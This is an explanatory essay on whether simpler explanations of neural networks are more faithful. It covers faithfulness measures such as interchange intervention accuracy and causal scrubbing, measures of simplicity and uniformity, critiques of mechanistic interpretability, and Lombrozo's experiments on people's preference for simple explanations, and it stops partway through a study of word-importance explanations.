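# Simplicity and faithfulness in explanations of neural networks

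## How simplicity and faithfulness are defined and measured

Mechanistic interpretability researchers examine the internal activity of trained neural networks and try to explain, in terms a person can follow, what the parts do and how the network arrives at its outputs. Their published explanations tend to be short and to apply one account to many parts of a network, many inputs or several networks. It is far from obvious that a short explanation is more likely to be true. That depends on what "simple" and "true to the network" mean, and each term covers several quantities that can give conflicting results.

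### Networks and explanations of them

A neural network is a mathematical function made of a long chain of simple arithmetic steps. An input, such as a picture or a sentence, enters as a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored numbers called weights, adds up the results, usually applies a fixed operation such as turning negatives into zero, and passes a new list to the next layer. These intermediate numbers are the network's activations. The last list is the output, which in a language model gives a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. Training sets the weights by starting from random values and repeatedly adjusting them slightly until the outputs on a set of examples are close to the desired ones.

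Researchers can read every weight in a neural network, repeat every computation exactly and alter any activation, and still not know what method the network uses. In the terms of the vision scientist David Marr, they know the implementation but not the algorithm. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes this situation at length.

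An explanation is a proposed account of the algorithm a network uses to produce some behaviour, including which parts do what. For example, Redwood Research's 2022 write-up *Causal Scrubbing* examines a small network that classifies strings of brackets as balanced or unbalanced. In the proposed explanation, two attention heads (components that carry information from one position in a text to another) test whether the string starts with an opening bracket and has as many closing brackets as opening ones, and another head tests whether the nesting depth ever goes negative. These heads and the relevant connections between them form a circuit, meaning a subset of the network's components and connections that supposedly carries out the behaviour.

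The usual way to test such an explanation is ablation, in which researchers overwrite a component's activity and observe the effect on the output. They may replace the activity with zeros (zero ablation), its average (mean ablation), or its value on another, randomly chosen input (resampling). Redwood Research prefer resampling because the claim "this part doesn't matter" usually means that the part carries no information about the input that the behaviour depends on, and rarely that the network would work without the part. Using a value from another input removes just that information while leaving the component in a state it could normally be in.

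Not every explanation picks out components of the network as built. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so many researchers first translate a layer's activity into a different vocabulary with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second, smaller model that rewrites a list of activations $x$ as a sum of items from a large dictionary,

$$x \approx \sum_j z_j d_j,$$

where the $d_j$ are the dictionary's items, or features, and almost all of the coefficients $z_j$ are zero for any one input. Its training penalises both poor reconstruction and the use of many features at once. Researchers then label each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it, and the explanation of a layer's state becomes a short list of labels.

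### Two kinds of faithfulness

An explanation is behaviourally faithful to the extent that it gives the same outputs as the network, and mechanistically faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's own. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the mechanistic kind "explanatory faithfulness" and define it layer by layer. Over a stated distribution of inputs, the activations $s_i$ that the explanation implies at layer $i$ should closely match the network's actual activations $x_i$. An explanation can be behaviourally faithful without being mechanistically faithful. For example, two sorting programs can return the same answer on every list but use different algorithms, so an accurate account of one would give all the right outputs for the other but describe its intermediate steps incorrectly.

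A weakness of the layer-by-layer test is that some computations spread over several layers, and the number of layers is partly an arbitrary design choice. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) therefore applies the requirement to whichever parts the explanation identifies. A reader should be able to use the description of each part $f$ to rebuild a function $\hat f$ that stays within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of what the part computes, $d(f,\hat f)\le\varepsilon$. This rules out descriptions such as "a mathematical function", which fit any component but don't give enough detail to rebuild it.

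Plausibility is the degree to which an explanation convinces a person, and a plausible explanation can be entirely unfaithful. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, point to several cases in which reasonable-looking accounts turned out to be incomplete, or to be confabulations with no basis in the network. A position paper, *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argues that researchers too often assume without checking that a method represents the network faithfully, and it lists the "seductive allure" of visualisations among the obstacles to better work. Simplicity makes it easier to confuse plausibility with faithfulness, since short explanations are easier to grasp and readers may mistake that ease for accuracy.

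### Measures of faithfulness

The crudest measure of faithfulness is agreement, the share of inputs on which the explanation and the network give the same answer. When the network gives a wrong answer, a faithful explanation has to give the same wrong answer.

Agreement ignores confidence. Suppose a network gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and the explanation gives it 0.6. Both answer "yes", so agreement is perfect, but the explanation has missed how sure the network is. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence picks this up. For a network's output distribution $P$ and an explanation's distribution $Q$,

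$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_y P(y)\log_2\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)},$$

which is zero when the two distributions are identical and comes to about 0.33 bits in the example.

Both quantities are behavioural as long as researchers compute them on ordinary runs. To reach the mechanism they have to interfere with it, and the standard way of doing so is the interchange intervention. Take two inputs, a base $b$ and a source $s$. Run the network on the source and record the activity of the parts that supposedly hold some variable $V$. Then run it on the base, with that recorded activity pasted in. Perform the same swap on variable $V$ in the explanation. If the explanation has the mechanism right, the two altered runs end in the same answer. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, define interchange intervention accuracy as the share of all pairs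 of inputs for which this happens:

$$\mathrm{IIA}=\frac{1}{|X|^2}\sum_{b,s\in X}\mathbb{1}\Big[\mathrm{Int}(H,b,s,V)=\kappa\big(\mathrm{Int}(N,b,s,\Pi(V))\big)\Big].$$

Here $H$ is the explanation, $N$ the network, $X$ the set of inputs, $\mathrm{Int}$ the result of the swap, $\Pi(V)$ the part of the network aligned with $V$, and $\kappa$ a rule that turns the network's raw output into an answer.

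In their toy example, a network receives two inputs, $p$ and $q$, each 0 or 1, and should output "true" only if both are 1. It has two internal units, with values $h_1=0.45p+0.05q$ and $h_2=0.05p+0.5q$, and outputs "true" when $h_1+h_2$ exceeds 1. It is right on all four possible inputs. The natural explanation is that $h_1$ stores $p$, $h_2$ stores $q$, and the output is "true" when both stored values are 1. If the base input is (0, 1) and $h_1$ is replaced with its value from the source input (1, 0), then under this explanation both stored values are 1 and the output should be "true". But in the network $h_1$ is now 0.45 and $h_2$ is 0.5, which add up to 0.95, so the output is "false". Over both units and all pairs of inputs, interchange accuracy is 81.25%, even though behavioural agreement is 100%.

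The 81.25% figure also makes the explanation look better than it is. Of the 32 possible swaps, the network gets all 24 that should give "false" right, but only two of the eight that should give "true". The explanation "the network always outputs false" would match 30 of the 32 altered runs, so in this case a plainly worse explanation scores higher. Geiger and colleagues then train the network on one such swap, after which it reaches 100% interchange accuracy and its ordinary behaviour is unchanged.

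Larger networks seldom reach 100%. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) says a perfect match is unlikely for any network trained on a complex task and interprets lower scores as degrees of approximation. Each score applies to one alignment, meaning one choice of which activity stands for which variable, and *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) calls an algorithm a faithful interpretation of a network only relative to such a choice. *CAuSE* (2025) also uses the swap, but replaces the yes-or-no comparison with the KL divergence between the two altered output distributions.

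Any such score is an average, and it means little until one knows over what. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, makes this explicit. Draw an input $x$ from a stated distribution $\mathcal D$ and an intervention $i$ from a stated distribution $\Pi$ (a different use of the letter from the one above), measure the disagreement $d$ between network and explanation on a scale from 0 to 1, and define fidelity as

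$$F=1-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal D,\;i\sim\Pi}\,[\,d\,].$$

If each internal variable has a 10% chance of being swapped, the test is mild. At 50% it is severe, and the same explanation can earn quite different scores. Asiaee also separates this sort of claim, that a simpler object can stand in for the network, from the weaker claim that certain components support a behaviour. Researchers often test the weaker claim by patching. They run the network on a clean prompt and on a corrupted one, copy the chosen components' activity from the clean run into the corrupted run, and compute

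$$\Delta=\frac{g_{\text{patch}}-g_{\text{corr}}}{g_{\text{clean}}-g_{\text{corr}}},$$

clipped to lie between 0 and 1, where $g$ is some score of the behaviour in each run. A value of 1 means that the chosen components restore the behaviour entirely. It does not tell anyone how they do it.

### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing, a method from Redwood Research, tests a whole explanation at once by swapping activations. The explanation must be a diagram of steps that specifies which part of the network corresponds to each step. The procedure then replaces activations in every way that should not change the network's behavior if the explanation is right.

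Suppose a network receives three numbers, and the explanation is that part A checks whether the first exceeds 3, part B checks whether the second does, part D checks whether either test succeeded, and part C is irrelevant. A's test has the same result on the inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4). If the explanation is right, running the network on one input with A's activity taken from the other shouldn't hurt its performance. Neither should changing the second and third numbers on their way into A, or giving C any other input. The algorithm works back from the output towards the inputs, choosing at random at each step among the replacements that the explanation permits. If the network still performs as before, the explanation passes the test.

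Redwood Research scored explanations of the bracket network on a scale where 100% is the network's normal performance and 0% is its performance against shuffled labels. The explanation of how the first two heads get their information scored 88%, the explanation of the remaining head's input scored 84%, and the two combined scored 72%. The combined score is lower because a more detailed explanation permits more replacements, so it has more chances to fail.

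This complicates any comparison between long and short explanations, because an explanation can be short in two ways. It can leave a component out, which treats the component as irrelevant and lowers the score if that is wrong. Or it can mention the component but stay vague about how it works, which permits fewer replacements and makes a lower score less likely. A short explanation can therefore score well because it is vague. Redwood Research note that the method can also accept explanations that are false or incomplete in important ways, and that it cannot distinguish two features that always occur together in the data.

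### Three measures of simplicity

Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish three measures of simplicity, and a lower value on each means a simpler explanation. Parsimony is the number of entities the explanation posits. Description length, which they call conciseness, is the number of bits needed to write the explanation down in a given code, assuming given background knowledge. Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest computer program that generates the explanation. No general procedure can compute it, so in practice it is an ideal rather than a usable measurement.

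Two explanations can match a network's outputs equally well, yet the one with fewer parts can take more bits to describe. Suppose a network receives six binary digits and outputs "yes" when the first and last differ. One explanation is that a single component stores a table of answers for all 64 inputs. Another is that one component holds the first digit, a second holds the last, and a third outputs "yes" if they differ. Both explanations give the right output for every input. The table has only one part but takes 64 bits, one for each answer. The rule has three parts but takes only 10 bits, with three to identify each of the two digits and four to pick out one of the sixteen possible yes-or-no rules on two digits.

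| | Table of answers | Rule on two digits |
|---|---|---|
| Parsimony | 1 part | 3 parts |
| Description length, 6 digits | 64 bits | 10 bits |
| Description length, 20 digits | 1,048,576 bits | 14 bits |
| Kolmogorov complexity | short | short |

The table is simpler by parsimony, and the rule is simpler by description length. Their Kolmogorov complexity is nearly the same, because the table is regular enough for a short program to print it, however many digits there are. If the network had memorised 64 arbitrary answers, no short program could print the table, and no rule would be simpler than the table.

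A parsimony score also depends on what counts as one entity, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede. If each row of the table counts as an entity, the score rises from 1 to 64. The choice of measure has had practical effects on sparse autoencoders. Their usual training keeps the number of active features low, which optimises a form of parsimony. According to Ayonrinde and Jaburi, switching to description length discouraged needless splitting of features and gave a principled reason to stop enlarging the dictionary.

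For circuits, researchers often ask for minimality, meaning that no part can be removed without loss. A minimal circuit isn't necessarily simple, since the same network can contain one minimal circuit with five parts and another with fifty. The formal test allows for backup components by counting a part as necessary if removing it matters once some set of other parts has been removed. Researchers usually pair minimality with completeness, which requires the circuit and the full network to respond alike when the same parts are removed from each.

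Simplicity and faithfulness can share a single scale. Gauderis and colleagues borrow the principle of minimum description length from statistics, where the cost of an account is its own length plus the length of the corrections it needs:

$$L(\text{network's behaviour})=L(\text{explanation})+L(\text{behaviour}\mid\text{explanation}).$$

In the six-digit case, "the network always outputs no" takes almost no bits to write, but it is wrong on 32 of the 64 inputs, and listing those inputs takes about 61 bits. The 10-bit rule needs no corrections. Gauderis and colleagues set a threshold of faithfulness and look for the least complex explanation that meets it, rather than simply minimising the sum. They can do this because researchers have the network itself and not a noisy sample of its behaviour. They also caution that a short description can still be hard for a person to read, as in the extreme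 case of a compressed computer file.

### Uniformity

Uniformity is the degree to which one account covers many components, inputs or separately trained networks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat a closely related property under the names unification and co-explanation, and give a formula for the latter. For observations $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and an explanation $E$,

$$\mathrm{CoEx}(E)=\log\frac{P(x_1,\dots,x_n\mid E)}{\prod_i P(x_i\mid E)}.$$

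The ratio is above 1 when the observations' joint probability under the explanation is higher than the product of their separate probabilities. Suppose two attention heads might each either copy words or suppress them. Under an explanation in which both heads do the same thing, with copying and suppressing equally likely, the probability that both copy is 1/2. Each head has a probability of 1/2 of copying, so the product is 1/4. The ratio is therefore 2, and the co-explanation is one bit.

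A uniform explanation is often shorter, since a rule that covers fifty heads only has to be written once. But uniformity is not the same as brevity, since a short remark may describe only one head and a long, complicated rule may apply to every head in the network. Uniformity also risks inaccuracy, because the explanation will be wrong about every component that departs from the common pattern. Ayonrinde and Jaburi judge that work on circuits does poorly on uniformity, because researchers mostly study one circuit at a time and give explanations no credit for sharing parts with explanations of related tasks.

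### Why neither quantity is enough alone

The complete record of a network's arithmetic is a perfectly faithful explanation of the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call it the straightforward explanation. By their criteria, it is accurate, precise, causal and open to refutation, and for any single input it is a formal proof that the network gives the output it does. But it compresses nothing, treats every input separately and predicts nothing new. In his slides for a talk, *Guarantees-Driven Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross describes the explanation "I ran the model" as 100% faithful and "100% useless for many applications", and attributes the problem to its length. He proposes requiring compact proofs, which are formal guarantees of a network's accuracy that a good explanation makes shorter. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) developed such proofs for a small network in *Compact Proofs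 of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*.

At the other extreme, some summaries are simple and wrong. Some language models contain induction heads, which are attention heads that help continue a repeated pattern by raising the probability of "B" after "A B … A". In the simple textbook account, an earlier head marks each word with the word before it, and the induction head finds places where that mark matches the current word and copies the word there. When Redwood Research scrubbed a two-layer network according to this account, the network kept only 35% of its performance. They then let the head compare three consecutive words instead of one, opened extra routes for information from the first layer, and treated three other heads as special cases. This amended account recovered 86%, so it is much more faithful on this measure, though longer and harder to remember. One of the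 researchers later said they were "pretty confused" about how to interpret such percentages, so the gap between the two scores is safer to rely on than either score.

### Three comparisons

"Are simpler explanations more faithful?" can refer to three different comparisons, and evidence about one may say little about the others.

The most familiar way to measure the tradeoff between simplicity and faithfulness is to shrink a single explanation. Researchers remove components from a circuit, or allow a sparse autoencoder fewer features, and plot faithfulness against size. Some loss is almost inevitable. If the larger explanations include the smaller ones as special cases, the best large explanation is always at least as faithful as the best small one. A drop in faithfulness therefore shows how much is lost by shrinking the explanation, and is no evidence against simplicity as a guide to the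 truth. The shape of the curve is more informative, especially whether most of the faithfulness remains after most of the parts are removed.

When two explanations fit equally well, choosing the shorter one loses no accuracy. The table and the rule for the six-digit network are an example. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite a real case in which two research teams studied the same algorithmic task and arrived at mechanisms that each looked valid but cannot both be right. When incompatible explanations meet the chosen criteria, the explanation is not identifiable, and simplicity is one possible tiebreaker. More of the same behavioural tests cannot show whether the simpler explanation describes the mechanism the network really uses.

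Testing rival explanations on new inputs can show which one still holds. Ayonrinde and Jaburi separate an explanation's accuracy, the probability it gives to the data used in building it, from its fruitfulness, the probability it gives to data that came later. Suppose the second digit happened to equal the first in every input tested so far. The rules "first differs from last" and "second differs from last" then fit equally well and are equally long, and we can tell them apart only by testing an input whose first two digits differ. A third rule might be "first differs from last, except on one particular input", where that input hasn't been tested. The rule without the exception is shorter, and it will also predict better unless training happened to leave that exception in the weights.

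## Why researchers favour simple, uniform explanations

Interpretability researchers give several reasons for preferring short explanations that cover many cases. Some concern the people who have to read and check an explanation, and others concern the networks themselves. Only the reasons about networks give grounds for expecting the simpler of two explanations to be more faithful.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi make a similar distinction. They call a property of explanations a virtue if, other things being equal, explanations with more of it are more likely to be true. They call a property a value if scientists look for it in practice, for whatever reason. Researchers' preference for simplicity makes it a value, but they are right to prefer it only if it is also a virtue. If researchers tended to prefer explanations that are easy to present, for example, ease of presentation would be a value but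 probably not a virtue.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that simplicity is one of the three virtues that matter most in choosing between explanations. They rely on philosophers of science such as Samuel Schindler for the claim that such virtues indicate truth. Their own case studies instead examine what the field's methods reward. They judge that the methods generally reward accuracy, differ in how much they reward simplicity and mostly do not reward uniformity. If so, the field undervalues uniformity. These ratings of four methods are their own, and they did not survey researchers.

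### Explanations that people can read and check

The most practical reason is that people can take in only a limited amount of information. Some explanations give each part of an input, such as each word of a sentence, a score for how much it contributed to the output. In *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020) point out that an explanation that gives weight to every part may be faithful but too difficult for anyone to use. *Explaining by Removing* (2020), a comparison of many methods of this kind, describes a tradeoff between simplicity and completeness. A fuller explanation conveys more about the model, but a complicated one can overload readers and give them a false sense of understanding.

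*Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) argues that a model's complexity is often a misleading guide to how well people can interpret it, and that outside circumstances can also have a large effect. The more serious objection to favouring simple explanations is that people's limited attention explains why researchers publish them but is no reason to believe them. Training rewards a network for accurate outputs, whether or not anyone can follow how it produces them.

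Some researchers also treat compression as a sign of understanding. Someone who knows the rule behind a long sequence of numbers can remember the rule instead of memorising the sequence. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that good explanations compress observations by exploiting regularities in them. *Interpretability as Compression* applies this idea to sparse autoencoders, treating each one as a scheme for sending a network's activations in a short message. Requiring a short message is stricter than requiring few active features, which on its own favours extremely wide dictionaries. Identifying one feature takes about 10 bits in a dictionary of a thousand and about 20 in a dictionary of a million. Halving the number of active features therefore doesn't shorten the message if the dictionary has to grow from a thousand features to a million (ignoring the bits for the coefficients).

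*Interpretability as Compression* requires a further property besides a short message before counting a sparse autoencoder as interpretable. Hendrycks and Hiscott raise a more basic objection in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), an essay for AI Frontiers. They argue that much of a network's complexity handles cases that no simple rule gets right. Compression drops those cases first, although they are often the ones where a system does something dangerous. They quote the psychologist Bob Rehder, who found that looking for an explanation encourages human learners to search for general patterns and may lead them to overlook exceptions.

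A long explanation is also harder to validate. Each additional part could be wrong, and researchers can adjust any unconstrained part to fit whatever they observe. Ayonrinde and Jaburi make this complaint about sparse autoencoders. Some of the features they produce have little effect on the network's later computation, so the values of those features are in effect free parameters. Researchers also enlarge the dictionary, or permit more active features, without clear justification.

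But how easily researchers can test a claim depends on what it predicts, and length is a poor guide to that. In causal scrubbing, a method for testing explanations, a short explanation can score well just because it is vague. Short claims also fail in ways that the original tests don't reveal. Hendrycks and Hiscott describe a 2021 study of BERT, an early language model, in which researchers collected the sentences that most strongly activated a single neuron and found a compelling pattern. In another dataset, the same neuron responded most strongly to a different kind of sentence.

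### Simplicity as a sign of truth

Scientists have long treated simplicity as evidence that an explanation is true. Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, quotes Isaac Newton's rule that we should admit no more causes than are true and sufficient to explain what we see. Newton justified the rule by saying that nature "is pleased with simplicity". Modern statisticians make the less metaphysical argument that a complicated hypothesis has more freedom to fit accidents of the data at hand, and when it does, it predicts new data worse than a simple one would.

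The statistical argument for simplicity applies only partly to neural networks. Researchers have direct access to the network, so there is less noise for a complicated explanation to fit. But they still test explanations on a limited set of inputs, and an explanation with many adjustable parts can fit the peculiarities of that set.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi add a criterion that they take from the physicist David Deutsch, who holds that a good explanation is hard to vary. They define it with a score,

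$$hv(E)=\log \mathrm{Acc}(E)-k(E),$$

where $\mathrm{Acc}(E)$ is the probability that explanation $E$ gives to the observed data and $k(E)$ is its complexity. An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit raises this score. Suppose that we measure both terms in bits, and that someone wants to add an exception that takes 20 bits to write. The exception is worth adding only if it makes the observed data more than $2^{20}$ times as probable, or about a million times. This rules out exceptions that merely rescue an explanation from one awkward result. The difficulty is that the score depends on $k$, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that the right measure of simplicity for interpretability is still an open question.

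Both arguments would apply to explanations of anything. Another argument, specific to neural networks, is that simple explanations may tend to be true because training tends to produce simple networks. *An analogy for interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that regularisation, a common addition to training that penalises large weights, steers networks towards simpler, more general solutions and away from an incomprehensible mass of facts and rules of thumb. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold a related view, that networks develop internal structures that compress information about the world as they learn to generalise, and that a good explanation uncovers those structures. If so, a short explanation could be faithful because the mechanism it describes is also short.

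Another forum post, *a brief note on simplicity bias 1*, explains why a bias towards simplicity need not produce a simple result. Among strings of 20 binary digits, only one consists entirely of zeros, while 184,756 contain exactly ten ones. Suppose a random process favours simple strings so strongly that each string with ten ones is a thousand times less likely than the string of zeros. The process is still about 185 times as likely to produce some string with ten ones as to produce the string of zeros. Similarly, training could favour every simple mechanism over every complicated one and still usually end in a complicated one. Theory and measurement are needed to determine how strong the bias is compared with the number of complicated alternatives.

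Small weights also don't guarantee a short explanation. A network could spread a computation over thousands of small weights, which would keep the penalty low but require a long description of the computation.

### One account for many networks

Researchers also favour uniform explanations because such explanations can save work. In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues proposed the hypothesis, known as universality, that separately trained networks form similar features and circuits. If it holds, a team that works out a circuit in one network has learned something about others, and does not have to study each new model from scratch.

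Ayonrinde and Jaburi would like building blocks that recur across tasks within one network as well as across networks. Their example is induction heads, since there is evidence that language models use the same ones for many different tasks. They borrow a distinction between sciences that look for general laws, such as physics, and sciences that describe and classify particular things, as biology is often said to do. They suggest that a researcher who catalogues every feature in a network may resemble a biologist who names all the beetles in an ecosystem and learns nothing about how they evolved. They also claim that sciences that look for laws have historically made faster progress.

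Ayonrinde and Jaburi report, however, that attempts to find the same representations and algorithms in many networks have had mixed results. The hypothesis that networks share them would save researchers work if it were true, but that doesn't make it more likely to be true. It also makes being wrong more harmful, because a researcher who applies an explanation to a new network without checking it may carry over a mistake. And a science can succeed even if it has to catalogue many particular cases, as biology has.

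### The objection that networks are messy

Hendrycks and Hiscott think the search for clean mechanisms misjudges what networks are. They class modern AI models as complex systems, like the weather, living organisms and the human mind. In such systems, huge numbers of components interact through many weak connections, and the whole has properties that a few components alone would not have. Meteorologists do not forecast by following individual molecules, and few psychologists explain behaviour neuron by neuron. People can seldom fully explain even their own choices. A driver often can't say why they picked one parking space over the one beside it, because many small influences produced the choice. Hendrycks and Hiscott say it is only an assumption that a network's reasoning consists of steps a person could grasp.

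They also point to the difference in size between a model and its explanation. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind might take up a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. If such a short text could capture what the model does, they argue, engineers could presumably have built a far smaller model. They cite a similar remark by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could determine whether an image contains a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved long ago.

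Hendrycks and Hiscott suggest that researchers persist in seeking simple explanations because of taste. AI has long had "neats", who want tidy and complete theories, and "scruffies", who accept messy solutions that work. They describe mechanistic interpretability as a field that attracts neats. This amounts to treating the simplicity of a mechanism as a value and not a virtue, in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's terms.

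They support the argument with several disappointing results. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly matter most to a network, barely changed when researchers set some of the network's layers to random values. In a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights, researchers at DeepMind spent months identifying a group of components involved in one task, but the components performed worse when the task's format changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. These cases don't all support the same conclusion. A method that produces similar pictures for random and trained networks is unfaithful, but a simple, faithful explanation might still exist. The Chinchilla result is more relevant because it suggests that a compact explanation left out parts of the network that the behaviour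 depends on.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) replies to the charge that the field is reductionist by pointing out that mechanisms exist at many levels. A neuroscientist can treat the firing of a neuron as a single step in one explanation and break it down into the opening and closing of ion channels in another. Neither level is more real than the other, and a mechanistic explanation can use whichever suits the question. A researcher who explains a network through large-scale patterns of activity may therefore be describing a mechanism just as much as one who works with single neurons.

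This answers the charge of reductionism, but the position of Williams and colleagues also weakens the case for taking simplicity as a sign of truth. They reject the idea that a network has one correct decomposition, and would judge decompositions by how well they support causal understanding, prediction and intervention. On that view, a neat decomposition is not shown to be the network's real structure by being neat, because there is no single real structure. Their reply also does not address the exceptions that compression leaves out.

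The argument from size counts against a one-paragraph explanation of everything a model does, but work on circuits usually aims to explain one behaviour. A short account of how a network checks brackets could be correct even if explaining the whole network would take millions of such accounts. The comparison with the weather is also imperfect, because researchers can read the full internal state of a network and rerun it with one part changed, while meteorologists cannot do this with the molecules in a storm.

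Hendrycks and Hiscott still prefer simple, uniform explanations, but they apply them to larger units. They favour representation engineering, which Hendrycks helped to develop. Researchers using this method look for patterns across many neurons that correspond to characteristics such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken those patterns. Hendrycks and Hiscott quote the physicist Murray Gell-Mann's advice to work at the level where the most things stay constant and to look for general rules there.

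### One disease or two

None of this work shows how interpretability researchers choose between two explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi infer what researchers value from the methods those researchers use, and Hendrycks and Hiscott's remarks about taste are conjecture. A direct test would be to show researchers pairs of explanations with known faithfulness and different lengths, and record which ones they trust. Psychologists have run experiments roughly like this, but not with interpretability researchers or explanations of neural networks.

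In Lombrozo's experiments, students diagnosed aliens on an imaginary planet. One alien had two symptoms, sore "minttels" and purple spots. Either a single disease had caused both symptoms, or the alien had two diseases that each caused one. When participants were asked for the most satisfying explanation and were told nothing about how common the diseases were, 96% chose the single disease. Of those, 39% explained their choice by saying that it was more probable, and only 17% cited its simplicity.

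One disease may be more probable than two, so in the next experiment Lombrozo told each of 144 participants how many of the planet's 750 aliens had each disease. The numbers varied between groups. In the most extreme case, 50 aliens had the disease that causes both symptoms, while 610 had one of the other two diseases and 620 had the other. If the diseases are independent, about 504 aliens have both of the common ones, so the two-disease diagnosis is ten times as likely. Still, 39% of that group chose the single disease. In a third experiment, 108 participants saw the aliens on a screen, some with a sign of disease and some without, and were never given a total.

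| Odds of one disease against two | Chose one disease (numbers on paper) | Chose one disease (cases on screen) |
|---|---|---|
| 15 to 1 | 94% | 96% |
| 9 to 10 | 89% | 59% |
| 2 to 3 | 61% | not tested |
| 1 to 2 | 67% | 56% |
| 1 to 10 | 39% | 41% |

Lombrozo fitted a statistical model to the results on paper. The participants as a group responded to the frequencies about as strongly as they should have, but behaved as if the single disease had started out about four times as likely as the pair (95% confidence interval 2.3 to 6). The two-disease diagnosis therefore had to be about four times as likely as the single disease before the group would divide evenly. Poor arithmetic doesn't seem to explain this preference. Most participants could solve a problem that required multiplying probabilities, and those who solved it were not significantly more likely to choose the two diseases.

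Participants who chose the simple diagnosis also tended to misremember the evidence. In the on-screen experiment, the single disease affected about 7% of aliens. When the pair was twice as likely, participants who chose the single disease estimated its frequency at 19% on average, compared with 8% among those who chose the pair. When the pair was ten times as likely, the averages were 29% and 10%. Participants who chose the single disease did not overestimate the other two diseases in the same way, and Lombrozo concludes that their choice most likely distorted their estimate, rather than the reverse.

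The preference was much weaker when the evidence was explicit. In a final experiment, at odds of 2 to 3, Lombrozo told one group directly that about 73 aliens had both diseases. Only 17% of them chose the single disease, compared with 61% at the same odds earlier. Asking another group for the "most likely" explanation instead of the "most satisfying" one did not have this effect, and 46% still chose the single disease. *How Does Explanatory Virtue Determine Probability Estimation?* reports a similar result. When participants knew the joint probabilities, simplicity had little or no effect on their estimates, and scope, meaning how much an explanation covers, mattered most.

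If interpretability researchers behave like these students, simplicity should sway them most when the scores for two explanations are close or hard to interpret, and least when the longer explanation clearly scores better. This extrapolates from alien diseases to neural networks, and researchers, unlike most students, are trained to distrust their intuitions.

### Simplicity or ease

Pacer and Lombrozo (2017), in *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root*, later found that people prefer explanations with fewer unexplained causes, rather than fewer causes overall. A long causal chain in which everything traces back to one root cause can therefore seem as simple as a short one. The preference for simple explanations also depends on how causes and effects connect. In *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, a study of 544 adults, it was strongest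 when one or two causes had to explain two independent effects, as in the alien diagnoses. It was modest when either one cause or two jointly sufficient causes explained a single effect, and it reversed in a third arrangement.

The most direct challenge is a recent preprint, *Re-Evaluating the Role of Simplicity in Explanation Evaluations*. Lombrozo's model attributed the effect to people's prior probabilities, the likelihoods they assign before considering the evidence. But the preprint reports that when participants estimated those probabilities, they made mathematical mistakes that favoured the complex explanation. Their final judgments sometimes showed a preference for the simple one, but this disappeared when the researchers described the complex explanation more accessibly or after participants had seen several similar scenarios, even though the number of causes stayed the same. The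 preprint concludes that people may be responding to how easily they can process an explanation, and that the number of causes may matter little.

Not all recent work agrees. *Simplicity beyond probability* argues that simplicity directly influences how people judge explanations, beyond any hints it gives about prior probability and fit to the evidence. *Simplicity is Used to Promote Accuracy (vs. Efficiency) in Explanation Evaluations*, another preprint, with 766 participants, concludes that people rely on simplicity to be accurate, not to save effort.

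Diagrams, familiar terms and well-chosen names can make an explanation of a neural network easier to process without reducing the number of parts in it. If people respond to ease rather than simplicity, they could trust a clearly drawn circuit with forty components more than a badly described one with ten, even though presentation has no bearing on which circuit is more faithful.

### Simplicity in word-importance explanations

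One study has examined what happens when people prefer simple explanations of language models in particular. Sinha, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Simplicity is not as simple as you think*, used explanations that give each word in a text a score for its importance to the model's answer. They took their measure of simplicity from Bhatt and colleagues. First convert the scores into shares of the total, ignoring minus signs, so that $p_i$ is the share of word $i$. Then compute the entropy,

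$$S=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i.$$

An explanation is simpler when the importance it assigns to words has lower entropy. For the sentence "I had a bad day", the entropy is 0, the lowest possible value, if all the importance falls on "bad". It is 0.47 bits if "bad" has 90% of the importance and "day" has 10%, and 2.32 bits if all five words have equal shares.

An odd consequence of this measure is that averaging two of the simplest possible explanations can produce one of the most complex. Bhatt and colleagues give an example with two features. One explanation puts all the weight on the first feature, with a score of −1, and another puts it all on the second, with a score of 1. Both have an entropy of 0. Their average gives the features scores of −0.5 and 0.5, which has the highest entropy possible for two features. Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, warn that the measure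 is convenient to compute but may not match how people think about complexity.

Sinha and colleagues first asked three annotators to compare pairs of explanations for film reviews. For each pair, the annotators chose which explanation was simpler, which emphasised the words they would have paid attention to themselves, and which made more sense. They largely agreed about which was simpler (correlations between annotators ranged from 0.84 to 0.92), but much less about which made more sense (0.23 to 0.32). Their judgments of simplicity were only weakly related to their judgments of emphasis (0.29) and sense (0.27).

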